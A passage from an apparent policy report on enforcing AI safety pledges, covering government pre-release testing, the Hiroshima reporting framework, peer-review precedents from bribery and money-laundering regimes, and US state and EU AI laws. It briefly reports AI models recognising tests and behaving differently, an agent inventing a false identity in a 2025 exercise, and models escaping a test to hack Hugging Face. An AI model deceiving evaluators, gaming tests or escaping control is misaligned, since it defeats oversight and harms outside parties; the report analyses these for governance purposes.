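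In August 2024 the American institute signed memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes the memoranda as not legally binding. Within months, the American and British institutes had jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release.

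The two institutes ran separate tests of o1 on cyberattacks, biology and software development, and gave OpenAI their findings before the model came out on 5 December 2024. On cyberattacks they reached opposite rankings. The US institute found that o1 solved 45% of 40 challenges, against 35% for the best earlier model tested. The UK institute used a different set of challenges and found that o1 solved 36% of the apprentice-level tasks, against 46% for the best earlier model tested. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* (2024) cautions that small differences may fall within the margin of error. If only one institute had tested the model, its government would have been more confident in that institute's ranking, and possibly wrong.

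The institutes had access to the model for only a limited time, and the version they received had trouble using tools, which they had to work around. They warned that a better-tuned version might score higher. The British institute did not publish its biology findings, so outsiders could not compare the two countries' results on the most sensitive subject.

The American centre signed agreements with three more developers in May 2026, having already renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit the Trump administration's priorities. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (2026) reports a total of more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none, so that testers can see what a model is able to do without those restrictions. The agreements also allow testing on classified systems.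 This access is much deeper than the Network's exercises involved, but it belongs to one government, which does not have to share its findings with other countries, such as Kenya or Japan.

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. In the 2025 exercise, one agent invented a false identity for an official application and added that such "simulations" call for responsibility. The English results contained at least two such cases for one agent and five for the other. Current frontier models suspect tests much more often. Testers can count how often a model mentions its suspicion, but according to the Network's guide, a model may recognise a test without saying so, and nobody yet has a good way to measure this. A pre-release test that finds no problems is therefore weaker evidence of safe behaviour than it used to be.

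### Have the tests changed what companies do?

The joint exercises have put little pressure on developers. The Network named the two models in the multilingual test but reported the results under the labels A and B, so customers could not tell whether Mistral or Google had the weaker safeguards. Keeping the results anonymous probably made it easier for governments to take part, particularly France, where Mistral is based. The report offers developers advice, such as training and testing models on material written in other languages, but no developer has publicly said that the exercise led it to change its model.

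Direct work with companies has had clearer effects. In *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025), OpenAI described how the American centre found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take over a user's session. The company fixed them within one business day of the report. The British institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on ways around its safeguards against biological misuse, and some led to fixes. In *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), Anthropic similarly reported that one attack the testers devised led it to redesign part of its defences.

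These are real changes in behaviour, and the companies probably would not have made them when they did without the testers. But the companies chose which examples to publish, and both had a commercial interest in fixing the flaws. The changes were also repairs to products that the companies still released. NIST says the American agreements support "voluntary product improvements" but does not name any.

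No institute's finding is publicly known to have led a company to cancel a release or delay it for long. Neither the American centre nor the British institute can order a company to do either. The European Commission has stronger powers, but it uses them as an EU regulator, not on behalf of the Network.

The closest case is the restricted first preview of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The officials' assessment affected the release before they had reached a result. OpenAI could have refused the government's request, whereas Anthropic had to comply with the order suspending Fable 5 because it rested on export-control law.

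## Public reporting and peer review

Governments that can't order a developer to fix a model can still make the model's failings public. Most often, the developer itself reports on how it manages risks. In a peer review, signatories examine how the others have carried out their commitments and publish what they find.

### From a report to a safer model

Suppose a developer has promised to let outsiders test its models, and each year it publishes a report on how it did so. Four things have to happen before the report makes anyone safer:

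1. The developer reports accurately on something that matters.
2. Readers compare its answers with a standard or with other developers' answers, and notice if they are poor.
3. Some of those readers can reward or punish the developer. A hospital may choose another model, an investor may sell shares, or voters may demand a law.
4. The developer expects this and improves its testing, not just its report.

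Each step can fail. A developer may lie, leave things out, or not know the truth. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues that disclosure works when a trade secret is the main obstacle, as with software that American courts use to predict reoffending. It works badly when a model recognises tests and changes its behaviour, because the developer then has no reliable results to disclose. Rost alone rated the six cases behind this argument, and presents the argument as a hypothesis.

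The third step is the weakest for severe risks. A hospital cares whether a model makes mistakes with its patients' records. It has much less reason to care whether the same model could help a stranger make a pathogen, because it would bear almost none of that harm. Investors are only beginning to treat trustworthy AI as something that affects a company's business, according to the OECD's *Investors matter for the future of trustworthy AI. Are they ready?*

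Rival states have reason to keep a promise when *p* × *L* > *g*, where *p* is the chance that others notice a breach, *L* is the loss if they do, and *g* is the gain from breaking the promise. A public report can raise *p*, but *L* depends on whether any of the others will respond.

### The Hiroshima reporting framework

In March 2024, G7 ministers asked the OECD to develop ways of monitoring whether organisations apply the Hiroshima code of conduct. The OECD tried out a questionnaire with 20 organisations that summer and opened it to others in February 2025. Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, an independent study of the first year, count 39 questions in seven sections:

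- how the organisation identifies and evaluates risks;
- how it manages them and protects its information;
- what it publishes about its systems;
- who is in charge, and how it handles incidents;
- how it tells people that AI produced something;
- what safety research it pays for;
- how its work benefits society.

Twenty-five organisations published reports in 2025. After a revision in May 2026, the OECD published 31 new reports on 2 October and four more in November. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Cohere and apparently Google have reported under the new version. So have the Paris transport operator RATP and a Korean school, Fayston Preparatory.

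The frontier developers are less well represented than these totals suggest. Of the twenty companies that signed the Seoul commitments, only six have ever reported, and one of those, Amazon, has not reported since 2025. Meta, xAI and Mistral have never reported. According to the OECD (2026), Mistral was one of about 55 organisations that pledged in May to use the new version. About 20 of them had done so by the end of November. The pledge had no deadline, so the others have not broken it.

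Some developers could not have joined because the first version was open only to organisations from OECD members, members of a related AI partnership, and countries that adhere to the OECD's AI recommendation. This excluded organisations from China and from 13 countries that officially support the Hiroshima process, including Kenya and the United Arab Emirates, where the Seoul signatory G42 is based.

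### What the reports contain

The OECD analysed the first 20 reports in September 2025. Its summary, *G7 AI transparency reporting*, describes widespread use of adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. Developers of highly capable models had set thresholds that trigger extra safeguards, and larger technology firms had more advanced ways of evaluating risk. Few organisations had put technical markers on AI-generated content, though most told users when AI was involved.

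These findings describe what organisations wrote, which may differ from what they do. Bogen and colleagues read 24 reports, surveyed 110 people and interviewed some of the people who had designed or used the framework. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one concentrated on its models, so readers often could not compare the reports directly. Few reports gave error rates or test scores, and most did not distinguish measures already in place from planned ones.

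Some of this was due to the questionnaire's wording. Many questions took the form "Does your organisation do X?", which a company can answer with "yes" and a paragraph about its values. But Bogen and colleagues also found that companies under intense public scrutiny, which could have given the most detail, sometimes gave less. They linked instead to their own policy documents, which they can later rewrite. The Brookings Institution, which published the study, takes donations from Google, Microsoft and Amazon, but this criticism does not favour its donors.

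The best evidence that the framework had any effect comes from within the companies. University of Tokyo researchers interviewed 11 of the first 19 participants and report in the OECD's *The HAIP Reporting Framework* that many valued the preparation as much as the published report, because departments had to agree on terms and on who was responsible for what. This benefit doesn't depend on anyone reading the report. However, the interviewees had all chosen to take part, and none is known to have changed a decision about a model because of the process.

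The May 2026 update made the answers easier to compare. According to the OECD's *Inside AI risk management*, model developers, application developers and organisations that only use AI now get different questions, and several questions combine tick boxes with written explanations. The update also added questions about agents. From the answers, the OECD's *Governing agentic AI* finds that 26 of the 31 organisations build or use agents, that 20 of those 26 report specific ways of identifying the risks, and that eight assess the whole system, including the tools and data an agent can reach.

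Eight out of 26 is a useful figure, since an agent's danger depends heavily on what it can access. But the OECD says on the framework's website that it does not review or verify reports, and that taking part does not mean it endorses an organisation's practices or certifies that the organisation follows the code. The count also gives a small consultancy's answer the same weight as OpenAI's.

Political support for the framework looks thin. In December 2025 G7 ministers recognised "the interest in its continued uptake", as quoted in CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*, a timeline from an American advocacy group. Six months later, at Évian, G7 leaders did not mention the process. A company that stays out therefore risks little from the governments that created the framework.

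### Bribery in Vietnam

Most evidence that peer review can change companies' behaviour comes from other fields. The OECD's Anti-Bribery Convention, in force since 1999, requires governments to punish their companies for bribing foreign officials. Officials from two other member countries lead each review. They look at the law and whether prosecutors use it, and the reviewed government can't block the report's publication.

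In 2008 such a report criticised Britain for dropping an investigation into BAE Systems' arms deals with Saudi Arabia and for still lacking a modern bribery law. It warned that business partners and development banks might have to check British companies more carefully. Parliament passed a new bribery law in 2010, but British reformers had wanted one for years, so the review probably did more to speed up the law than to cause it.

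Jensen and Malesky (2017), in *Nonstate Actors and Compliance with International Agreements*, studied foreign companies in Vietnam to test whether the reviews reduced bribery itself. Asking the companies directly about bribes would have been misleading, because the convention gives companies from member countries more reason to hide bribes as well as less reason to pay them.

They therefore used a list experiment in an annual business survey from 2010 to 2016. In a typical list experiment, half the companies see a list of, say, three harmless activities, and the other half see the same list plus paying a bribe. Each company says only how many of the activities it has done. If the first group averages 1.50 and the second 1.75, about 25% of companies paid a bribe, but nobody can tell which ones.

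Jensen and Malesky then compared companies from member countries, mostly Japan and South Korea, with companies from non-members, mostly Taiwan and Singapore. Around 25% of all the companies had paid bribes while registering their business. A tougher round of reviews began in 2010, with visits to each country to see how it was implementing the convention. After that, bribery during registration fell by nearly 20 percentage points among companies from member countries and rose among the others.

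The fall came from a small group of companies whose home countries actively prosecuted bribery. Among companies from members that rarely prosecuted it, bribery stayed about the same. Jensen and Malesky suggest that concern for reputation kept these companies from bribing more, as companies from non-members did. The study reached no clear conclusion about bribes for government contracts, which about 19% of companies had paid.

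The rise among non-members complicates the result, because the study uses them to estimate what would have happened without the convention. Suppose, with invented numbers, that bribery falls from 25% to 10% among members and rises from 20% to 30% among non-members. The estimated effect is then −15 − 10, or −25 percentage points. But companies outside the convention may have bribed more because their competitors had stopped. Crippa, Malesky and Picci (2026) call this effect leakage in *Unpacking Compliance and “Leakages” in International Regimes*. If leakage caused half of the non-members' rise, the true effect on members would be −20 points, and the extra bribery by non-members would offset part of that reduction.

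Similarly, if reviews made signatories delay risky AI models, developers outside the agreement could take their customers. The study covers only one country and mostly East Asian investors, so its numbers may not apply even to bribery in other countries.

### Money laundering and public lists

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets 40 recommendations against money laundering and terrorist financing. They are not legally binding. Assessors from other countries visit each country, rate it on every recommendation and publish the ratings. The FATF also publishes lists of countries with serious weaknesses, and most listed countries agree to a plan with deadlines.

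Around 2010, the FATF revised its procedure so that a country generally came up for listing if it did badly on at least ten of the sixteen recommendations then considered most important. In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), Julia Morse found that listing significantly increased the number of countries that adopted laws against terrorist financing. International banks had moved money away from listed countries, which made it expensive to stay on the list.

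Other research supports the idea that the lists hurt countries. Using data on 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold of the International Monetary Fund estimated in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021) that listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. Countries that the FATF lists differ from others in many ways, such as quality of government, so some of this reduction may have other causes.

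Passing a law is also only an early step towards changing what firms do. For *Global Shell Games* (2014), Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as customers and asked thousands of firms around the world to set up companies for them. International standards require such firms to find out who the customer is, but in 48% of replies the firm did not ask for proper identification. Firms in tax havens, which had been under heavy pressure, were stricter than those in the United States. This fits Morse's account of how pressure works, and shows that practice can lag far behind the rules in a country with little to fear from a bad rating.

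### Climate pledges

The Paris climate agreement of 2015 relies on pledge and review. Each country chooses its own target, sets a new one every five years and reports on its progress every two. Experts check whether the figures are complete and consistent, but they don't judge whether a target is ambitious enough.

Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested this arrangement in a laboratory game for *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations* (2016). Participants played for real money and could avoid a shared loss if together they contributed enough. When they reviewed one another, they set higher targets and pledged more, but their contributions barely rose. A game among strangers leaves out influences such as voters and reputations built over decades, but the finding is a useful warning against counting pledges as results.

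Voters may respond somewhat better. In survey experiments with Americans, Dustin Tingley and Michael Tomz found that foreign criticism increased public support for complying with the Paris agreement (*The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance with International Agreements*, 2022). But they measured opinions, and the United States has since left the agreement for the second time.

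Countries have a mixed record under the agreement. Only 13 of 195 met the February 2025 deadline for new targets. Later that year, the UN's environment agency estimated that current policies would lead to about 2.8°C of warming this century, compared with the 3 to 3.5°C projected when governments adopted the agreement. Solar panels and batteries also became far cheaper over that decade, and nobody has convincingly separated the effect of cheaper technology from that of the pledges.

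### What successful reviews have in common

The three agreements differ from the Hiroshima framework on five conditions that plausibly matter:

| Condition | Anti-bribery reviews | FATF | Paris climate agreement | Hiroshima framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise standard | A required criminal law, and its enforcement | 40 detailed recommendations | Common accounting, but each country picks its target | 11 general actions |
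| Outside reviewers | Officials from two other members | Assessors from other countries | Experts who check the figures | None |
| Published rating | A critical report without a score | Ratings and lists | None | None |
| Repetition | Every few years, with follow-ups | Every several years, more often for listed countries | Reports every two years | Yearly, if the organisation chooses |
| Someone able to act | Prosecutors | Banks | Mainly voters | Customers and investors |

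Three cases can't show which conditions are essential, but the last condition, that someone can act on the findings, stands out. The anti-bribery reviews give no score and still seem to have worked where prosecutors acted on them. The Paris agreement requires careful accounting and regular reports, but nobody has much power over a government that misses its target.

Some of these conditions would be fairly easy to meet for AI. A standard can specify procedures precisely even while the science is unsettled. Reviews can also be repeated, though one every few years would be far too slow when developers replace their models within months. Sixteen of the 25 organisations that reported under the Hiroshima framework in 2025 reported again in 2026, so a yearly cycle is at least partly established.

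Outside review is harder to arrange because reviewers need confidential information. SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute have published grades for developers, but they worked mainly from documents and companies' own answers. Wang and colleagues also lacked confidential information when they scored the White House commitments. They recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a pledge, explaining what they did and whether it was new. Government institutes have better access but usually don't publish their findings.

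The hardest part is finding someone able to act on a review's findings. Banks respond to the FATF's lists because they can face heavy fines for handling criminal money. Few buyers of AI face any penalty for choosing a developer that neglects its tests. Governments, as large customers, could choose to buy only from developers that pass a review. But developers know that refusing to buy from one of them would also hurt the government, because there are so few frontier developers to choose from.

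### Paperwork and defensive answers

Companies that reported under the Hiroshima framework strongly oppose being ranked. When researchers presented a draft scoring system at a meeting in Tokyo in June 2025, several participants objected that it would discourage companies from taking part and turn reports into advertising. Others told the OECD that rankings could penalise honesty.

The objection is serious, even though these companies have an interest in avoiding comparison. If a developer loses points for every incident it discloses, it will look for reasons not to classify events as incidents. Outsiders would then see the number of reported incidents fall without knowing whether the models had become safer. The same problem made ordinary surveys useless for studying bribery.

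In the 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for heart surgery by hospital and surgeon. David Dranove and colleagues found in *Is More Information Better?* (2003) that hospitals responded by operating on healthier patients, and that sicker patients fared worse. An AI developer could similarly choose tests it expects its model to pass.

Organizations that issue ratings also come under pressure. The World Bank ranked countries by ease of doing business until 2021, when it ended the ranking after investigators concluded that staff had altered data to improve China's position.

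Public verdicts are still possible, but these concerns affect what they should measure. Reviewers could judge whether a developer reported and fixed its problems, rather than how many it had. They could compare each developer with a fixed standard, so that one company's honesty would not improve a rival's rank. They could also check a sample of answers against internal records, which polished writing would not change. A short review would limit the paperwork.

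### A small peer review for AI

Five governments would be enough to start peer review. If two countries review each member, five is the smallest group in which no two countries have to review each other. Britain, Canada, France, Japan and South Korea could do it, since all five have institutes in the International Network. They would be arranged in a circle, and each would review the next two. A government would then have less reason to be lenient in the hope of a favour in return.

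Once a year, the reviewers would ask three questions about every new frontier model that the government had bought:

1. Did one of the five institutes test the model before release?
2. Did the developer reply in writing to every serious finding?
3. Did the ministry that bought the model see the findings and the reply before signing the contract?

The reviewers would see the test records, interview staff at the institute and the ministry, and answer each question with "yes", "partly" or "no". They would publish the answers within a month, naming the model and the developer and leaving out only details that would help an attacker. The reviewed government could add a reply but not block publication. The reviewers would check again six months later.

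The five governments would also agree in advance that none of their ministries would sign a new contract for a model while a serious finding remained unanswered. Developers would therefore lose sales if they ignored the testers, but not simply because the testers found a problem.

The review itself would be cheap. If four people spent three weeks on each country, the five reviews would take 60 working weeks, or about 1.3 years of one person's time. At IFP's estimate of $350,000 a year for a technical employee, that is roughly $450,000 plus travel. The tests would cost far more, but the institutes are already supposed to run them.

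The arrangement would leave out the American and Chinese governments but would cover American developers that sell to the five governments. The American government might treat the purchasing rule as an attack on its companies. A developer could also decide that the five governments' contracts are worth less than an early launch. Models that developers use only internally would not be reviewed.

The governments could at least test whether the review works by having two of them introduce the purchasing rule a year before the other three. Observers could then compare how often developers answered serious findings from institutes in each group. Developers sell the same models everywhere, so a rule in two countries might lead them to answer more findings in all five, which would make the effect look smaller than it was. Five countries are also too few for a firm conclusion, but no existing AI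 pledge was introduced in a way that allows even this comparison.

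## Binding rules and penalties

A signatory that gets a bad review loses little unless someone can fine it, stop buying from it or keep it out of a market. Scholars have disagreed for more than thirty years about how much such penalties matter. Some think that when governments break agreements, it is usually because the text is unclear or they can't carry it out, so help works better than punishment. Others think that governments keep most of their agreements because they promise so little.

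### Help or punishment

Chayes and Chayes argued in *On Compliance* (1993) that governments seldom break treaties deliberately. Officials spend months or years negotiating a text and can refuse terms that go against their country's interests. Once a rule exists, they tend to follow it by routine, because weighing the costs and benefits each time takes too much effort.

Chayes and Chayes blamed most failures to comply on unclear wording, lack of capacity and the time that large changes take. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, only about half of its members had fully met their duty to report their use of the harmful chemicals. Most of the others were developing countries that lacked the expertise to collect the data, and threatening them would not have provided it. The remedies that follow are better ways to settle disputes about meaning, more openness,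 and practical help such as the Multilateral Fund.

Sanctions are expensive, and governments rarely use them. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, 700 kilometres from the nearest border, although a treaty with the United States allowed early-warning radars only at the edge of the country. Washington protested for years but never seriously tried to leave the treaty, and Moscow eventually agreed to remove the radar. Persuasion was not the only factor, since the United States had tied progress on later arms agreements to the radar's removal.

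Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accepted that compliance is generally high but drew a different conclusion. They imagined a school official who hears that orchestras make few mistakes even after losing most of their rehearsals, and decides that rehearsals are useless. The orchestras may have switched to easier music. Governments can likewise choose treaties that are easy for them to keep. The important quality of a treaty is its depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it.

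A model of two countries that each start with a 100% tariff shows why deeper treaties need stronger penalties. If one country breaks an agreement to cut tariffs, the other suspends it temporarily. A threat to suspend it for two periods is enough to protect a 5% cut. As the agreed cut grows, the temptation to cheat rises faster than the benefit of cooperating, and even a threat to end the agreement forever can't protect a cut of more than about 37%. The numbers depend on the model's assumptions, but the pattern would hold wherever deeper commitments make cheating more tempting.

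Their best real example is oil pollution. From 1954 to 1978, governments limited the amount of oil that tankers could discharge at sea, but discharges were several times the legal limit. Governments then required tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water, and let ports detain ships that lacked the right certificate. One day in detention cost an operator about $20,000, far more than a typical fine, and compliance became almost perfect. Supporters of the first view also cite this case, because an inspector can see a tank much more easily than a discharge in mid-ocean. The new rule raised both the chance of detection (*p*) and the loss (*L*) in the condition *p* × *L* > *g*.

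Downs and colleagues conceded that new technology, prices and ideas had done more for cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined. Negotiators have little control over those factors, but they can write a penalty into a treaty.

### Why one compliance rate fits both views

A report card that shows only compliance rates doesn't show how much a promise changed what developers do. Suppose ten developers promise to give outside testers 20 days with each new model, and nine of them do so. The compliance rate is 90% regardless of how much time they gave before. The promise added nine days of testing per round of models if each developer had already been giving 19 days, but 135 if each had been giving five.

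The tenth developer's failure is just as hard to interpret. It may have been unable to find a qualified evaluator, in which case a list of evaluators would help. Or it may have cut the test short to launch before a rival, in which case it needs a deterrent. An observer would have to know what each developer did before the promise and why the tenth one broke it.

Both kinds of failure have occurred in AI. Kenya can't pay for frontier testing, and no fine would change that. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had the money and staff to keep their promises to stop at a danger threshold, and they understood those promises because they had written them. The companies weakened the promises anyway, and the reason they gave most openly was competition. Assistance can do little about this second kind of failure.

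### What studies of treaties found

In *International Treaties Have Mostly Failed to Produce Their Intended Effects* (2022), Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues tried to settle such questions with statistics. They searched about 24,000 records for quantitative studies of treaties among three or more countries and found 224. Poirier explained in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that about 82 of these studies gave enough detail to combine their results. The analysis covered 53 treaties.

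*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman's summary for policymakers, reports that treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. In the other five fields (the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security), the researchers found no significant effect in the intended direction. Enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, were the only design choice associated with better results in those fields. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency were not. Trade and finance treaties worked with or without enforcement mechanisms.

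This supports Downs and colleagues, and it counts against voluntary AI reporting, which relies on transparency alone. Treaties from smaller forums also seemed to do better. But two results fit the enforcement view poorly. Trade treaties did not need penalties to work, and treaties had larger effects when researchers measured them at signing than after ratification or entry into force, when penalties could apply. Poirier suggests that the negotiations themselves may change behaviour, because they bring officials together and attract attention.

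The method also has limits. To compare outcomes as different as tariffs and child labour, the researchers converted each result into a Z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error. An effect of 2 points with a standard error of 0.5 scores 4, while an effect of 10 points with a standard error of 5 scores only 2. The scores therefore measure how clearly a study detected an effect, not how much good the treaty did. An average across a field can also hide successes like the tanker rule.

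The larger problem is that states choose which treaties to join. *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (von Stein, 2005) examined an International Monetary Fund rule under which members promise not to restrict payments for ordinary foreign trade. Countries that accept the rule tend to follow it, but they may have accepted it because their economies could already comply. The treaty would then select reliable countries without making them more reliable. Von Stein's paper criticised an earlier study by Beth Simmons, who replied with Daniel Hopkins in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005). They argued that a treaty can both select reliable countries and make them more reliable, and that von Stein's statistical method relied on strong assumptions.

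Selection can also make a treaty look worse than it is. The studies associated the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child with more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suspect that repressive governments sign human rights treaties for diplomatic credit because ignoring them has few consequences. If such governments would have behaved badly anyway, the convention did not cause the harm. Negotiators may also include penalties mainly in treaties that states already expect to comply with. The finding on enforcement is therefore a reason to try penalties in AI agreements, but it doesn't prove that they would work.

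### Which pledges became law

No international body can fine an AI developer, so the first penalties have come from domestic law. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, places most of its duties on companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the Illinois law as modelled largely on the other two.

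The EU relies on its AI Act and a code of practice that it published in July 2025. The Act sets out general duties for the developers of the most capable models, such as assessing and reducing systemic risks, and the code explains in detail how to meet those duties. A developer that signs the code can rely on it to show that it complies with the Act, while one that refuses has to show this some other way. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but the Act binds both.

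| Promise | California, New York and Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework (Seoul, 2024) | Large developers must publish one and keep to it | Signatories of the code must write one and send it to the AI Office |
| Report on what models can do (White House, 2023) | A public report on each new frontier model | A report to the AI Office before release |
| Let outsiders test models (White House, 2023) | No general duty, though Illinois requires compliance audits from 2028 | Required by the code, with exceptions |
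| Protect model weights (White House, 2023) | The framework must cover security | The Act requires adequate security |
| Hold back a model if its risk stays too high (Seoul, 2024) | Only if the developer's own framework promises it | Required by the code |

The American laws are unusual in that a developer writes its own framework and the state can then fine it for breaking that framework. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), an expert study commissioned by the governor, called its general approach "trust but verify". *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that usually favours light regulation, agrees that mandatory transparency is the right start because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

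The law still lets companies choose what goes into their safety frameworks, so a company can legally drop the Seoul promise to hold back a dangerous model. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have addressed this gap by banning the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final act does not include the ban. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December with amendments that brought it closer to California's law, as Gluck (2026) explains in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*.

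New York's law still differs from California's in some ways. Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* notes that New York exempts universities doing research and covers only models developed or operated at least partly in the state.

Illinois has stricter compliance checks than the other two. From January 2028, each large developer must pay an independent auditor to examine its compliance every year. The law also regulates the auditor's access and the publication of the results, according to LegiScan's bill summary, *IL SB0315*. This is the first legal duty in the United States that requires regular outside checks on whether developers follow their own frameworks. But the auditor must report a developer as compliant even if the framework it follows is weak.

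### Whether the pledges shaped the laws

The state laws closely resemble the Seoul text, and some evidence suggests that the pledge influenced them. California's legislators wrote in the findings at the start of SB 53 that major developers had already voluntarily adopted published frameworks as good practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. The voluntary frameworks therefore gave lawmakers both a model to copy and a reason to make it compulsory. The Seoul deadline probably led several companies to write their frameworks, so the pledge deserves some credit for the laws.

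Other evidence suggests that the pledge and the laws had a common origin. Anthropic published its framework in September 2023. In February 2024, three months before Seoul, the Californian senator Scott Wiener introduced an earlier bill, SB 1047, that required developers to write a safety protocol. The EU's governments gave the AI Act final approval on 21 May 2024, the day the Seoul summit opened, so the pledge can't have influenced the Act, though it may have influenced the later code. Companies, researchers and legislators were discussing the same ideas at the time, and those ideas may have shaped the pledge and the laws separately.

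In July 2025, Senator Scott Wiener said in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* that the main new provisions of SB 53 drew on recommendations from the governor's experts. Wiener had a reason to credit them because he needed the governor's signature, but the timing fits his account, since the experts had reported only weeks earlier.

Counting the state laws would exaggerate the Seoul pledge's influence. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on published frameworks and mentions bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. But New York deliberately aligned its law with California's (Carnegie Endowment, 2026), and Illinois borrowed from both. If the pledge influenced California's law, the other two are mostly copies of that law and not separate successes for the pledge.

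The pledges probably influenced what the laws contain more than whether they passed. Companies find it hard to call a duty impossible after advertising that they already perform it. This also helps to explain why the promise to publish a framework became law in the United States. Most large developers could keep that promise easily, whereas stopping development could be a heavy burden and has remained voluntary there.

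### How large the fines are

| Law | In force | Maximum fine | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | $1 million per violation | Attorney general |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million | Attorney general |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027, audits from January 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million | Attorney general |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission |

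The Illinois figures come from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. In both New York and Illinois, the higher amount applies to repeat violations.

The American fines are very small for companies of this size. Suppose a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue expects to earn an extra $50 million by releasing a model before its tests are complete. A single $1 million fine would not stop it even if it were certain to be caught. In the EU the maximum fine would be $600 million, so a chance above one in twelve of paying it would be enough to deter the company. Regulators rarely impose the maximum, and a developer also risks lawsuits and damage to its reputation. A $1 million fine would deter developers mostly through publicity, if at all.

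California once considered much larger penalties. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, SB 1047 would have allowed penalties of up to 10% of what the developer spent on computing power for the model for a first violation, and up to 30% for later ones. For a model that took $1 billion of computing, those penalties could have reached $100 million and $300 million. The bill also required annual outside audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. SB 53 was milder from the start, and *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that it was weakened further after lobbying by the technology industry.

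There has been little enforcement to judge so far. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work on their own for long periods, and it acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous. The dispute is an example of the ambiguity that Chayes and Chayes describe, and it shows that a pledge can be enforceable and still unclear. California has not announced a fine over the release, and there appears to be no public record of any fine under SB 53 or under the EU's rules for general-purpose models. The European Commission has had the power to impose fines for only four months, and developers have until August 2027 to make models they released before August 2025 comply.

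SB 53 had its first serious failure within eight months, when OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The law did not cover the incident, and Wiener called that gap a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). OpenAI may have wanted to appear responsible after an embarrassing accident, and a stricter law would also bind its rivals. Whatever its motive, a legal duty gave people something specific to amend. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out the law, concludes that California still needs to make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents. The report's contributors know the subject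 well but are not entirely detached, because some have since taken jobs at Anthropic, OpenAI and the state office that receives the incident reports.

### The Council of Europe's treaty

The Council of Europe opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024, and the United States, Britain and the EU signed on the first day. Canada and Japan followed in February 2025. The treaty enters into force about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council members, have ratified it. It had not met that threshold by the end of 2025. Switzerland shows why ratification is slow. Its government decided to ratify in February 2025 but gave officials until the end of 2026 to draft the necessary legal changes for consultation.

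Even in force, the convention would do little to constrain frontier developers. It applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For all other companies, each state may either apply the convention's obligations or take "other appropriate measures" against the risks. The treaty excludes national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect national security. It also excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A developer could therefore train a dangerous model and keep it in the laboratory without clearly falling under the treaty.

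Nobody would inspect or fine a state that ignored its obligations under the convention. Each party must report to a conference of all the parties within two years of joining and regularly after that, and must set up an independent body at home to oversee compliance. States that disagree about what the treaty means are supposed to negotiate or find another peaceful solution. Hoffman and colleagues found no benefit from oversight and transparency without enforcement, so their results give little reason to expect much from this arrangement. The convention may still matter in countries whose courts can apply treaties directly. It also gives people affected by AI decisions a right to complain and to effective remedies, though these provisions have more to do with welfare systems and police software than with pathogens or AI models that escape human control.

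### Losing a market

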